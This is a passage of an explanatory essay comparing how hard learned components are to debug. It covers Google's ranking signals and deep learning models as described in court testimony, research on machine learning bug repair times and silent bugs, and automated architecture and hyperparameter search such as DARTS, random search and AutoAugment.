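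Microsoft went further in 2021 with a 135-billion-weight model, described in *Make Every feature Binary*. Many of its 9 billion features record whether a particular word in the search occurs together with a particular word on the page. Engineers could inspect what the model had learned about some of these pairs, such as that "Hotmail" is linked to "Microsoft Outlook", the service's later name, and that people searching for "baseball" rarely click on pages about hockey. But the features pass through further network layers, so a pair doesn't add a fixed number of points as it would on Google's debugging screen. The model also retrains on new clicks every day and goes live automatically, so an engineer investigating yesterday's bad result may be looking at a slightly different model.

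Microsoft reported that the new model increased clicks on the top results by almost 2% and reduced rephrased searches by more than 1%. These figures measure relevance and don't show how hard the model was to repair. Nayak testified that Google scored three to four points higher than Bing on its 100-point quality scale, but Google also had far more users to learn from, so its lead doesn't settle the comparison either. Kim's notes give no source for the claim about Microsoft's difficulties. Nayak had never worked at Microsoft and told the court only that he had heard it used a lot of machine learning.

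### What hand-crafted signals got wrong

One early Google signal compared how often people clicked a link with how often Google showed it. Like YouTube's learned ranking, it favored results already at the top. Suppose the top result for "currency conversion" gets 30 clicks per 100 showings and the second gets 15. If an average page would get 30 clicks in first place and 10 in second, the second result is outperforming its position and should move up, but ranking by raw click rate would keep it second. A Google engineer corrected the signal by accounting for position.

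Navboost, another click signal, is easy to understand. Search Engine Land's *The ABCs of Google ranking signals* quotes the former Google engineer Eric Lehman, who called it "just a big table" of how many clicks each page received for each search. An internal newsletter from 2014 described a problem with it. On mobile phones, the most-clicked result for "Norton Pub" was about a pub in Rochester, New York, which was no use to people elsewhere. The cause was obvious once somebody looked, and the natural remedy was to separate clicks by location, which Navboost now does.

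Content farms were harder to deal with. Google treated links as evidence of quality, and publishers exploited this by creating huge websites full of worthless articles to attract visitors and show them ads. Kim recalled that some paid students 50 cents an article. Engineers knew exactly how the link signal worked, but adjusting it was not enough. Google set up a page quality team around 2008 and developed new signals to identify authoritative sources. In 2025 Kim said that people still complained most about quality, and that AI was making the problem worse.

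Google also ranked a Holocaust denier's page first for "did the Holocaust occur", and learned of it from outside reports. A page that disputes the Holocaust may match those words better than a history book that assumes it happened. Google changed its ranking to put reliable sources first. No single rule about variety could have solved the problem, because varied results are useful for "Michael Jordan", a name several people share, but could put Holocaust denial next to history. Newspapers reported a result of this kind in December 2016, over a year after Google added its first deep learning model, so a learned signal may have contributed.

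### Learned models as extra signals

Google began using deep learning in search in 2015, but Nayak testified that it did not "turn over the ranking as a whole to these large models", as Fortune (2023) reported. Google adds their outputs to the other signals instead:

| Model | What it does |
|---|---|
| RankBrain | Adjusts the scores of the top 20 or 30 pages, using patterns learned from searches and clicks |
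| DeepRank | Scores relevance with BERT, a transformer that takes word order and context into account |
| RankEmbed | Turns searches and pages into lists of numbers, and finds pages whose lists resemble the search's |

RankEmbed compares a search with a page by multiplying the matching entries in their lists of numbers and adding the products. In an invented example with only two numbers per list, a search at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 with a page at (0.6, 0.8), but 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 with a page at (0.8, −0.6). The calculation is simple and extremely fast, but nobody assigned a meaning to the numbers, so an engineer can't tell from them why the first page scored higher.

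Google Search uses mostly hand-crafted signals to reduce tens of thousands of candidates to a few hundred, and other signals can outweigh a learned model's mistake. If DeepRank caused a bad result, the debugging screen could show that its score was responsible. Engineers could not trace the problem further, because Nayak could not say precisely what DeepRank had learned. They could reduce its influence or retrain it, but either change might affect many other searches.

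Nayak told the US District Court for the District of Columbia that handing everything to deep learning would be risky for any company because it would make ranking "very hard to control". Google had also ruled it out in a 2019 presentation, which described the technology as "still a black box". However, by 2023 DeepRank was taking over more of RankBrain's work.

Google also tried to make the learned signals easier to interpret. According to the US Department of Justice's notes, Nayak said engineers could break DeepRank's output into parts that resembled traditional signals, and that combining these with the traditional signals improved the results. Kim described a related system, eDeepRank, as an attempt to make such signals more transparent, but knew little about its details.

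In the thermostat example, a decomposed model might predict 4 for matching words and 3 for clicks instead of a single relevance score of 7. An engineer could see that the estimate for clicks was too high and correct only that part. This helps locate a fault but doesn't fully explain it, because the network could still base its estimate for clicks on a shortcut. Neither engineer gave figures on whether the decomposition made repairs faster.

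### Rebuilding search around language models

In January 2025 Nayak said that Google was rethinking its search system from the ground up, including how it finds pages, ranks them and displays the results. Large language models would have a more prominent role, but the time they take to run limited where Google could use them.

By August 2026 Google was using a learned model to judge page quality, an area it had originally strengthened with new signals to fight content farms. In ML@Scale's *One deleted model with one over-trusted agent*, Francesco Lorenzo, an engineer on the page quality team, describes a model that scores pages against Google's public guidelines for human raters, with the score feeding directly into ranking. If the model has replaced the older quality signals, the debugging screen can still show that a page won on quality, but engineers would have to examine the model to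 find out why.

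## Deep learning bugs compared with conventional bugs

Google's engineers said that readable ranking signals made faults easier to fix, but the court exhibits contain no repair times. Software engineering researchers have used public bug reports, mostly from the code-hosting site GitHub, to measure repair times and compare bugs in machine learning code with bugs in other code. Most of the machine learning bugs involve deep learning (neural networks with many layers).

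### Code, data, settings and weights

When a conventional program gives a wrong answer, engineers can usually find the mistake in its code. In a system with a learned component, the fault may also be in the training data, the settings or the weights. Here are four invented faults in an app that predicts how long a food delivery will take:

| Place | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The program shuffles the orders and the delivery times separately, so they no longer match | The model learns little beyond the average time |
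| Data | One city measures times from the order, the others from the pick-up | Estimates are inconsistent between cities |
| Settings | An engineer makes each correction to the weights too large | Training never settles on good weights |
| Weights | A road was closed during the training period, and the model learned that one restaurant is always slow | Estimates for that restaurant stay too long after the road reopens |

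The last of these is a shortcut, and it needs no mistake in the code at all.

None of the four would crash the app. A network's arithmetic works on any numbers in the right format, so customers would still see a plausible number of minutes. Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, define a silent bug as one that causes wrong behaviour without a crash, a hang or an error message. They went through 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, and found 77 reproducible silent bugs. In one, Keras changed a model's weights when loading it. The user had trained the tiny model to 100% accuracy before saving it, but got 50% after loading it again, which is no better than guessing between two classes.

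These are only the silent bugs that somebody noticed. Tambon and colleagues think users who get a poor result tend to suspect their own code before the library.

### Changing anything changes everything

A repair in one part of a system can also cause a failure in another. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 Google paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, calls this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Training fits all the weights together, so a change to one input can alter how the model uses the others. The principle also applies to settings and data selection.

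Suppose the delivery app gets its distances from a mapping model that reports 8 km when the true distance is 10 km. If deliveries take 3 minutes per true kilometre, the app learns a weight of 3.75 minutes per reported kilometre, and 8 × 3.75 gives the correct 30 minutes. When the mapping team fixes its model, the app receives 10 km and predicts 37.5 minutes, although nobody has changed the app. The mapping team may not know that the app uses its output.

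Sculley and colleagues also describe teams that train a small model to correct another model's output for a slightly different task, then train a third to correct the second. Each correction depends on the errors of the model before it, so improving any one model can eventually make the whole system worse.

The paper by Sculley and colleagues draws on engineers' experience and doesn't count how often the problems it describes occur. Some of these problems have little to do with learning. In its most expensive example, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code. Sculley and colleagues also say that machine learning code might make up at most 5% of a mature system.

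### Assigning blame in a captioning system

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) measured how much each part of a photo-captioning system contributed to its failures. The system had three trained modules. A visual detector listed words for what it recognised, a language model turned them into 500 candidate sentences without access to the picture, and a reranker chose the sentence that seemed to fit the picture best.

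*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) describes an image captioning system that produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake" for a picture with no blender. The detector had listed "blender", but with a low score of 0.57. The language model then generated the odd caption but ranked it only 108th out of 500, and the reranker chose it anyway. All three modules had made a mistake, so an engineer could make a case for repairing any of them.

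To find out which repair would help most, the researchers paid online workers to correct the output of one module at a time. They fed the corrected output back into the system, ran the remaining modules, and had workers judge the new captions for 1,000 photographs.

| What the workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| The detector's words | 68.0% |
| The language model's sentences | 59.3% |
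| The reranker's choice | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers wrongly expected that improving the detector would help more than improving the reranker. Even they couldn't tell from the system's captions which component to improve first.

Some corrections made captions worse. When workers removed a computer that the detector had wrongly listed for a picture of a teddy bear with glasses, the new caption mentioned a person instead, because the language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses. Correcting only the words for activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. This difference of seven captions could be due to chance, but the researchers found sentences such as "A woman holding an office" that show how these corrections could make captions worse.

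The full experiment cost $1,850, which is cheap compared with rebuilding three modules. But it worked only because the modules exchanged words and sentences, which people can read and correct. If developers replace all three with a single network trained from picture to caption, the intermediate results are long lists of numbers that nobody can correct by hand. The workers' corrections were also better than most real repairs would be, so the table shows something closer to the maximum each repair could achieve.

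### Do machine learning bugs take longer to fix?

Two studies have compared repairs directly, and they seem to disagree.

Lai, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative analysis of real issues in open-source machine learning projects*, selected 3,133 closed issues (entries in a project's public list of bugs and requests) from an initial set of 4,524 AI projects. A code change had resolved each one. They classed an issue as machine learning if its title contained a relevant keyword and the fix involved a file that used TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch, the most popular deep learning libraries. This left 147 issues from 27 projects. They then drew other issues at random from each project, as many as it had machine learning issues.

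Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems*, read a sample of 386 reports and fixes from 40 projects. They discarded 158 that were not real bugs, many of them questions or users' mistakes. Of the rest, 109 affected a machine learning component and 119 did not.

| | Lai and colleagues | Morovati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time open | Median of 25 days for machine learning, 11 for other issues | No significant difference |
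| Lines of code changed | No significant difference | Slightly more for machine learning |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) per fix | – | More for machine learning |
| People working on each fix | – | More for machine learning |

The two studies' results on how long issues stay open are closer than they look. Both teams used a test that compares every machine learning issue with every non-machine-learning issue. Their published figures imply that the machine learning issue stayed open longer in about 59% of pairs in Lai and colleagues' data and about 53% in Morovati and colleagues' data, where 50% would mean no difference. Morovati and colleagues had just over a hundred bugs in each group, so chance alone could easily move their 53% by seven points either way. They didn't find a difference, but they also didn't rule out one as large as Lai and colleagues found.

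The samples also differ. Lai and colleagues compared issues within the same projects, so a slow project couldn't distort the result, but Morovati and colleagues did not match their bugs this way. Of their 109 machine learning bugs, 83 came from projects that use PyTorch, but only 32 of the 119 other bugs did. If the teams behind those projects tend to make many small commits, machine learning bugs will appear to need more commits even if they are no harder to fix.

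However, Lai and colleagues counted requests for improvements, which can wait, as well as bugs. The issues that stayed open for more than 200 days included non-critical improvements, code clean-ups and fixes that took several rounds of changes. There were 23 such issues in the machine learning group and 14 in the other.

Neither team had data on how many hours developers worked, and an issue may stay open for a month because it is difficult or because nobody cares about it. Lai and colleagues suggest that the extra days went into retraining models or locating the fault, since the fixes were no bigger, but they did not measure the time spent on either. Morovati and colleagues suggest that developers may give machine learning bugs priority, which would hide extra work. About a quarter of their sample were pull requests (proposed code changes), and timing a bug from when someone proposes a fix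 would leave out the diagnosis.

Reading the two together, I think machine learning bugs probably take somewhat more effort than conventional ones, but the groups overlap heavily.

Machine learning fixes seem to hold up about as well as other fixes. Developers reopened 5.45% of the machine learning issues in Morovati and colleagues' sample and 4.2% of the others, which is not a significant difference. They reviewed machine learning fixes more often, accepting only 13.7% without a review, compared with 37.8% of the others.

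These studies compare different kinds of code at the same point in time. Neither team followed a single project to measure repair times before and after developers replaced a hand-written part with a trained one, which would test substitution directly. Both samples also consist almost entirely of faults that someone fixed by changing code. Lai and colleagues note that retraining can resolve an issue without a code change, but their selection rule excluded such cases. The classifier that recognised horses by a source tag had no faulty line of code, so a problem like that would rarely appear in either sample.

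### Locating and reproducing a bug

In *Towards Understanding the Challenges of Bug Localization in Deep Learning Systems*, Jahan, Shah and Rahman (2024) studied diagnosis separately from repair. They tested four tools that use a bug report to rank a project's files by how likely each is to contain the fault. BugLocator looks for files that share words with the report. BLUiR compares the report separately with comments and with variable and function names. BLIA adds error traces and the history of past changes, and DNNLOC combines word matching with a neural network.

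Each tool processed 1,795 reports from deep learning projects and 1,795 from conventional ones. The score is again average precision, averaged over all reports. A bug whose only faulty file comes second in the list scores 0.5.

| Tool | Deep learning | Conventional | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BugLocator | 0.314 | 0.459 | −32% |
| BLUiR | 0.257 | 0.385 | −33% |
| BLIA | 0.355 | 0.539 | −34% |
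| DNNLOC | 0.408 | 0.595 | −31% |

A bug in the fastai library shows why matching words is often not enough to find the faulty file. When a user switched on two training options together, one prevented a step of the other from running, and the program reported a training loss in the thousands. The bug report described the symptom well, but BugLocator ranked the faulty file 23rd, while DNNLOC ranked it fourth.

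Jahan and colleagues also read 385 reports from each group. In the deep learning projects, 40% of the bugs had a cause outside the project's own code, such as the operating system, the graphics processor or another team's library, compared with 10.65% in the conventional projects. All four tools did worse on these bugs, which is unsurprising because they search the project's own files.

It is less clear how much of the gap the outside causes explain. In smaller samples limited to bugs with causes inside the code, DNNLOC scored almost the same on deep learning (0.486) and conventional software (0.505). But those conventional bugs may have been unusually hard, since DNNLOC had scored 0.595 on the full conventional set. The conventional reports also came from only 12 projects, compared with 86 for deep learning, so the peculiarities of a few projects could have affected the comparison.

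Developers usually try to reproduce a bug before fixing it. This is harder with neural networks because training typically starts from random weights, so the same code gives slightly different results each time. In *Towards Enhancing the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Bugs*, Shah, Rahman and Khomh (2024) ran the code for each silent bug five times with different random starting points. They counted the bug as reproduced if the average result was within 5% of the reported result.

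The researchers reproduced 148 of 165 bugs (90%), compared with only 3% in earlier work they cite. Their sample made success more likely because most of the bugs came from Stack Overflow posts that included code and had an accepted answer. Even so, almost none of the code ran as posted, and the researchers had to supply missing data, settings or parts of the network.

Using substitute data can weaken a test for a reported bug. One user complained that a model's training loss stayed constant. The researchers replaced the user's data with random numbers, including random labels, and saw the same symptom. But a model can learn little from random labels, so correct code might also have produced a fairly flat loss.

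Shah and colleagues then asked 22 developers to reproduce two bugs each. Those who received hints about what information to look for and which changes to try reproduced 22.92% more bugs and needed 24.35% less time. With so few people and bugs, these figures are very rough, but they suggest that better bug reports would help developers reproduce bugs.

### Faults in large training runs

Testing the model alone misses many silent bugs. *torchtest2* (2026) describes a tool that checks a PyTorch model before training, for example by testing whether it can memorise one small batch of examples. One model failed this test because a developer had accidentally frozen its new output layer, so training couldn't change it. But such checks can't detect 15 of the 18 silent training errors that researchers had collected for an earlier tool, TrainCheck. The 15 included data lost in transfers between processors,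 compiler bugs, and a missing command to clear the previous step's gradients.

The hardware can also be at fault. A processor sometimes makes an arithmetic error without reporting it, which engineers call silent data corruption. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) studied the effects on language models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. Some errors looked like harmless noise, while others made the loss jump or stopped the model from improving. They propose watching for suspicious changes to the weights and recomputing the latest training step when one appears. This only mitigates the problem, since the faulty processor may make another error later.

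*TrainSDC* (2026) tested a similar approach by deliberately corrupting numbers during the training of two small language models. The detector caught 71% of the faults in one model and 63% in the other, but just over 40% in each when only ten numbers were corrupted at a time. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 normal steps, so false alarms would add little computation if the only response were to repeat a step.

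### AI agents that trace silent bugs

Silent bugs can also occur in the software that runs a trained model. One such bug in vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 by nearly 30% on a standard benchmark. The program kept producing fluent answers, and developers spent months on wrong explanations before they traced the bug to the code that limits how far back in the text some of the model's layers can use information.

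*Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a system of AI agents that diagnoses this kind of bug. It runs the same model in two programs, the suspect one and a slower one that developers trust. The agents work out which parts of the two programs correspond and write code to convert their intermediate results into the same format. Ekka then looks for the earliest part where the results start to differ persistently.

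Small differences are normal, because both programs round their numbers to save time and memory. Ekka therefore calculates an error ratio:

error ratio = (distance of the suspect result from the exact one) / (distance of the trusted result from the exact one)

The "exact" result comes from running the trusted program with much less rounding. Suppose it is 10.00, and the trusted program gives 10.02 with normal rounding. If the suspect program gives 10.03, the ratio of its error to the trusted program's error is 0.03/0.02 = 1.5, and the difference is probably just rounding. If it gives 11.00, the ratio is 50, and the agents have found a likely source of the bug.

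On a benchmark of real bugs, Ekka's first diagnosis was correct 80% of the time, at an average cost of about $30 per case. It also diagnosed four new bugs, which the developers confirmed. It identifies the suspect part, but people still have to fix it.

Other researchers use language models to search for silent bugs before users run into them. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) explains why no single check can catch them all. For instance, running the same calculation on two kinds of processor reveals numerical differences but not other wrong behaviour.

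Ekka has a similar limit, because it needs a program that runs the model correctly. If the model itself has learned a shortcut, both programs will give the same wrong answer, and the error ratio will stay close to 1.

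## Automated search for architectures and hyperparameters

Automated search for a network's architecture or hyperparameters produces a diagram or a short list of numbers, which developers can read. If learned components cause trouble mainly because people can't read them, replacing manual design with search should have caused less trouble than the other replacements.

### Grid, random and Bayesian search

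Developers used to choose hyperparameters, such as the learning rate (the size of each correction to the weights), by hand or by grid search, which tries every combination of a few values for each hyperparameter. With two hyperparameters, nine trials of grid search cover only three values of each, while nine trials of random search cover nine because every trial draws new values.

Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, showed that random search can outperform grid search because usually only a few settings have much effect. Suppose there are two settings and nine trials, but only the learning rate matters, and a tenth of its range gives good results. A grid tries three learning rates and has roughly a 30% chance of including a good one, while random search tries nine and has a chance of 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. The gap grows with the number of settings.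 *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives the example of six settings and 60 trials, which allow a grid only about two values per setting (60^(1/6)).

Knowing which settings matter helps in designing a grid, but Bergstra and Bengio found that the important settings differed even between fairly similar datasets. In their tests, random search matched or beat grid search on ordinary neural networks in a small fraction of the computing time. They also compared it with experts who had combined grid search and manual tuning on a harder type of network with 32 settings. Random search did equally well on four of seven datasets and better on one. Bergstra and Bengio acknowledged that manual tuning gives researchers some insight into how the settings affect performance, though the results are hard for others to reproduce.

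Bayesian search uses the results so far to choose the next trial. It fits a model that predicts the score of each untried setting and how uncertain that prediction is, then often picks the setting with the largest expected improvement, which is the average gain over the best result so far, counting any result that isn't better as zero gain. Suppose the lowest error so far is 5%. A setting that is equally likely to give 4.8% or 5.2% has an expected improvement of 0.1 points. One that is equally likely to give 4% or 8% has an expected improvement of 0.5 points, so the search tries it first even though its average error is higher. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra et al., 2011) found random search unreliable on the harder type of network it tested, and got significantly better results with methods based on expected improvement.

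### A network that proposes networks

An architecture search has three parts: a search space of permitted layouts, a strategy for choosing which to try, and a way to evaluate them. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used a second neural network, the controller, as the strategy. The controller generates a layout one choice at a time, and each choice depends on the earlier ones.

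For every layer, the controller chose a filter height and width from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and a number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64. That gives 64 options per layer and about 10²⁷ possible 15-layer networks, before counting the connections between layers, which the controller also chose. A program then built the network and trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The reward was the cube of the network's accuracy on 5,000 pictures held back from training. If the reward was above the running average, an update made the controller more likely to repeat those choices. Otherwise, the update made it less likely to repeat them. With an average of 0.75, for example, an accuracy of 95% gives a reward of 0.857 and makes the choices more likely, while 90% gives 0.729 and makes them slightly less likely.

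The controller tried 12,800 networks on 800 graphics processors. According to *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of a thousand papers, the search took two weeks and started the modern interest in the field. The best network had an error rate of 3.65%, against 3.74% for a comparable network designed by humans.

This result depended partly on human choices. People decided where to put two layers that shrink the image, and tuned the best network's learning rate and other settings with a grid search. They also added 40 filters to every layer, which reduced the error from 4.47% to 3.65%. Without the extra filters, the network found by the search would have had a higher error than the human-designed one.

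Zoph and Le could read the layouts and experiment with them. One 15-layer network had many rectangular filters, larger filters near the output, and many skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the layers that follow. Removing all the skip connections raised the error from 5.50% to 7.97%. The diagram doesn't show why rectangular filters should help.

### DARTS replaces the choice with a mixture

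Training every candidate from scratch took more computing power than most researchers had. Later methods used weight sharing, in which all candidates use one set of weights. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) combined weight sharing with gradient descent.

DARTS designs a cell, a small block that developers stack to form a whole network. Inside the cell, each connection can perform one of eight operations. They include several convolutions (layers of sliding filters), a skip connection that passes its input on unchanged, and "zero", which means no connection. Gradient descent can't choose between separate options, because there is nothing halfway between a convolution and a skip connection. DARTS therefore runs all the operations at once and mixes their outputs. Each operation has an adjustable number α, and its share of the mixture is

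share = e^α / (sum of e^α over all operations)

If a convolution, a skip connection and a pooling operation have α values of 2, 1 and 0, their shares are 67%, 24% and 9%.

The search alternates between adjusting the α values to reduce the error on held-back validation pictures and adjusting the ordinary weights to reduce the error on the training pictures. At the end, DARTS keeps only the strongest operation on each connection and the two strongest connections into each point of the cell. It then discards all the weights, and developers build a larger network from the cell and train it from scratch. In the example, DARTS keeps the convolution and removes the other two operations, although they supplied a third of the output.

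DARTS reached an error of 2.76% on CIFAR-10 after a search of four GPU days (one graphics processor running for four days). An evolutionary search had reached 2.55% but needed 3,150 GPU days.

### Random layouts did almost as well

Eight months after DARTS appeared, two teams reported that much simpler methods performed about as well. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) noted that earlier papers had compared their methods with very weak random searches. ENAS, an early weight-sharing method, had been compared with one random architecture, and DARTS with 8 for text and 24 for images.

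Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computing time as DARTS used and stopped unpromising networks early, which let them try more than 300 architectures for text and 700 for images. A second version used shared weights to score random architectures. The text results are perplexities, which are lower when a model predicts the next word better.

| Method | Error on CIFAR-10 | Perplexity on text |
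|---|---|---|
| Random search in the DARTS paper | 3.29% | 59.4 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 56.4 |
| Random search with shared weights | 2.85% | 55.5 |
| DARTS | 2.76% | 55.7 |

DARTS kept a small lead on images, and random search with weight sharing was less reliable than its best results suggest. A second run on text gave a perplexity of 56.5, and six runs on images averaged 2.92% error. But most of the advantage over random search reported in the DARTS paper came from comparing against a weak baseline. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 recent papers that introduced new search methods and found that none provided everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

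Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, ran three search methods ten times each and compared the results with single random architectures. On text, none of the methods was significantly better than random. On CIFAR-10, random architectures averaged 96.4% accuracy and the methods averaged 96.6% to 96.9%. The paper describes this as similar performance, though two of the three methods' leads were statistically significant in its own tests.

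To find the cause, Yu and colleagues trained all 32 layouts in a tiny search space separately and compared their true ranking with the one from shared weights. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and 0 if they are unrelated. Tau was −0.004. For image networks it was 0.195, which means shared weights put about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) found the same problem in another set of networks, where the layouts ranked first by shared weights were actually 15th to 19th.

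When Yu and colleagues trained the image networks separately, the search methods beat random selection by a significant margin. Separate training therefore fixed the problem, but it required the extra computation that weight sharing was supposed to avoid.

### Gains from the training recipe

Random layouts also did well because people had designed the search space carefully. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, trained 214 random layouts from the DARTS space, and their accuracy ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%. Training the same layout again from a different random starting point changed its accuracy by 0.13 percentage points on average and by up to 0.39. Many published differences between methods were therefore too small to mean much.

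The team then tested eight search methods on five datasets. The largest gain over random layouts on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points, and on some of the other datasets several methods did worse than random layouts. Changing the training recipe made a difference of more than 3 points. The best recipe trained for longer, added filters, and used techniques such as blanking out part of each picture. One of eight random layouts trained this way reached 98.15% accuracy, 0.25 points below the record at the time.

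Yang and colleagues also replaced the operations the search could choose from with a cruder set, and average accuracy fell by only 0.18 points. They concluded that the hand-designed structure of the cells mattered more than the operations the search selected. Researchers had therefore credited the search with gains that came largely from the parts people had designed. Those researchers could have found this out earlier by training random layouts with the same recipe.

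### How DARTS filled its cells with skip connections

DARTS could also fail badly. In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019) ran it on simpler search spaces, most of them subsets of the original. When each connection could be a convolution or a skip connection, DARTS chose skip connections almost everywhere. Skip connections have no weights, so a cell made mostly of them can't learn much. When the options were a convolution or random noise, DARTS chose noise for five of the eight operations in a cell.

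The problem was easy to see in the diagrams but not in the usual measure of progress, the validation error of the mixed network, which kept falling while the final layouts got worse. The researchers also built a space of only 81 layouts and trained every one. DARTS came close to the best layout, then moved away from it after about 40 passes through the data.

Zela and colleagues traced the failure to curvature, which measures how steeply the error rises when the α values change. At the end of a search, DARTS drops all but the strongest operations from the mixture. The higher the curvature, the more this abrupt change can raise the error. Across 24 layouts in one search space, curvature correlated with the final test error at 0.87.

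Their simplest repair stops the search when the curvature has risen by more than a third within five passes, and uses the layout from before the rise. The errors on CIFAR-10 are averages of three runs:

| Operations available on each connection | Standard DARTS | With early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Two preselected operations | 4.66% | 3.05% |
| Convolution or skip | 4.42% | 3.41% |
| Convolution, skip or zero | 4.12% | 3.71% |
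| Convolution or noise | 6.95% | 4.17% |

The gain in the third row is small compared with the variation between runs, but the others are convincing.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS*, offered a different explanation, arguing that a large α doesn't mean that an operation is useful. The input to a connection already mixes several earlier estimates of the right output, so it tends to be closer to that output than the result of a single convolution. Training therefore gives a larger share to the skip connection, which passes this input on, and its lead grows as the mixed network improves. In the space with only convolutions and skip connections, α was higher for skipping on 12 of 14 connections, but the convolution was the better choice on half of them.

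The repair keeps the same search and changes only the final selection. It removes each operation in turn, measures how much accuracy the mixed network loses, and keeps the operation whose removal reduces accuracy the most. This lowered the error in the original DARTS search space from 3.00% to 2.61%.

In both explanations, the damage occurs when DARTS turns a mixture into a single choice, and both led to repairs that worked. But the first explanation took 15 months to appear, and researchers were still revising it three years after DARTS. The readable diagram helped people notice the failure quickly, but it helped them much less in finding the cause, which was in the search process, not the layout.

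### A learned augmentation policy gives way to a random rule

Developers often alter training pictures, for instance by rotating them or changing their colours, so that a network learns to ignore such differences. In 2018 Ekin Cubuk and colleagues at Google published AutoAugment, which used a controller like Zoph and Le's to choose the alterations. A policy contained five pairs of operations, and each operation had its own probability and strength. With 16 operations, 11 probabilities and 10 strengths to choose from, there were (16 × 11 × 10)¹⁰ possible policies, or about 3 × 10³². To reduce the computation, the team ran the search on a small network with a fraction of the data, then used the best policy it found to train larger networks.

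A year later, Cubuk and several of the same colleagues found a flaw in this method. The best augmentation strength depends on the size of the network and the dataset, so a policy that suits a small task may be wrong for a large one. Their replacement, RandAugment, picks operations at random, and developers set only two numbers: how many operations to apply to each picture, and how strongly. They can choose both with a simple grid search on the real task. A standard network trained on ImageNet reached about 77.6% accuracy with either method.

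In 2021 Samuel Müller and Frank Hutter removed even those two settings with TrivialAugment, which applies one random operation at a random strength to each image. It matched or beat the searched policies in most of their comparisons. This is the reverse of Clune's pattern, in which learned solutions eventually replace hand-designed ones. Developers returned to a hand-written rule because it needed less compute and worked at least as well. They can also predict what it will do to a new dataset, since it has no fitted numbers that might suit only the old one.

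### What researchers learned from the logs

If developers use only the winning settings from an automated search, they learn nothing about the alternatives. van Rijn and Hutter (2017) warned of this in *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets* and proposed analysing the results of all the trials. Their method, functional analysis of variance, calculates how much of the variation in performance comes from each setting. An invented example with two settings shows the arithmetic:

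| Accuracy | Small batch | Large batch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| High learning rate | 74 | 66 | 70 |
| Average | 82 | 78 | 80 |

The averages for the learning rate are 10 points above and below 80, which gives a variance of 10² = 100. The averages for batch size, the number of examples per correction, are 2 points above and below 80, which gives a variance of 4. The four results have a total variance of 108, so the remaining 4 comes from the interaction between the two settings. The learning rate accounts for 93% of the variance, and batch size matters only when the learning rate is high.

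When there are many settings, the method first fits a model to the trials to estimate the results of untried combinations. Van Rijn and Hutter applied the method to three standard learning algorithms on 100 datasets and confirmed that the settings it ranked highest were the ones most worth tuning. They also recorded which values had worked well, and later searches that started from this record gave significantly better results.

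*From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis* (2025) points out that importance scores don't show whether to raise or lower a setting. In *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2019), the initial learning rate had the highest average importance, but a few combinations of settings with huge errors distorted the scores.

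For architectures, researchers went further and trained every layout in a search space. NAS-Bench-101, described in *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025), records the results for 423,624 image networks. Researchers trained each network three times at each of four training lengths, for a total of over 5 million training runs. *NAS-Bench-201* (2020) covers a smaller space of 15,625 layouts (5⁶), in which six connections each have five options. With such a table, researchers can look up a layout's accuracy and see how far a search result is from the best layout in the space. Yu and colleagues used NAS-Bench-101 this way to study weight sharing.

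*NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022) compared popular architecture search methods on 25 combinations of search space and dataset, and found that many conclusions drawn from a few benchmarks did not hold on the others.

### Why some AutoML users went back to manual work

AutoML tools automate much of this work for companies, including the choice of model and hyperparameters. *AutoML in The Wild* (2023) reviews earlier studies and reports that although the tools produced good models faster, data scientists trusted these models less than their own, mainly because the tools were not transparent.

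*Trust in AutoML* (2020) tested a possible remedy, which was to show users how their input data was distributed and how the tool created new features from it. Users of commercial tools had told the researchers they wanted this information. The researchers added it to screenshots of a real product and compared them with the original interface. Screenshots are suitable for measuring trust, but not for testing whether the extra information helps anyone debug a faulty model.

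*Whither AutoML?* (2021) found that such displays were not enough for important industrial projects, where people had to justify their choice of model. Six participants had gone back to fully manual development to get more control. Many experienced users also wanted to customise the tools more, while some people found the existing options too many.

These are opinions and choices rather than repair times, but they show that some users needed to explain how a result came about and change it themselves, as well as read it.

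### Language models run the search

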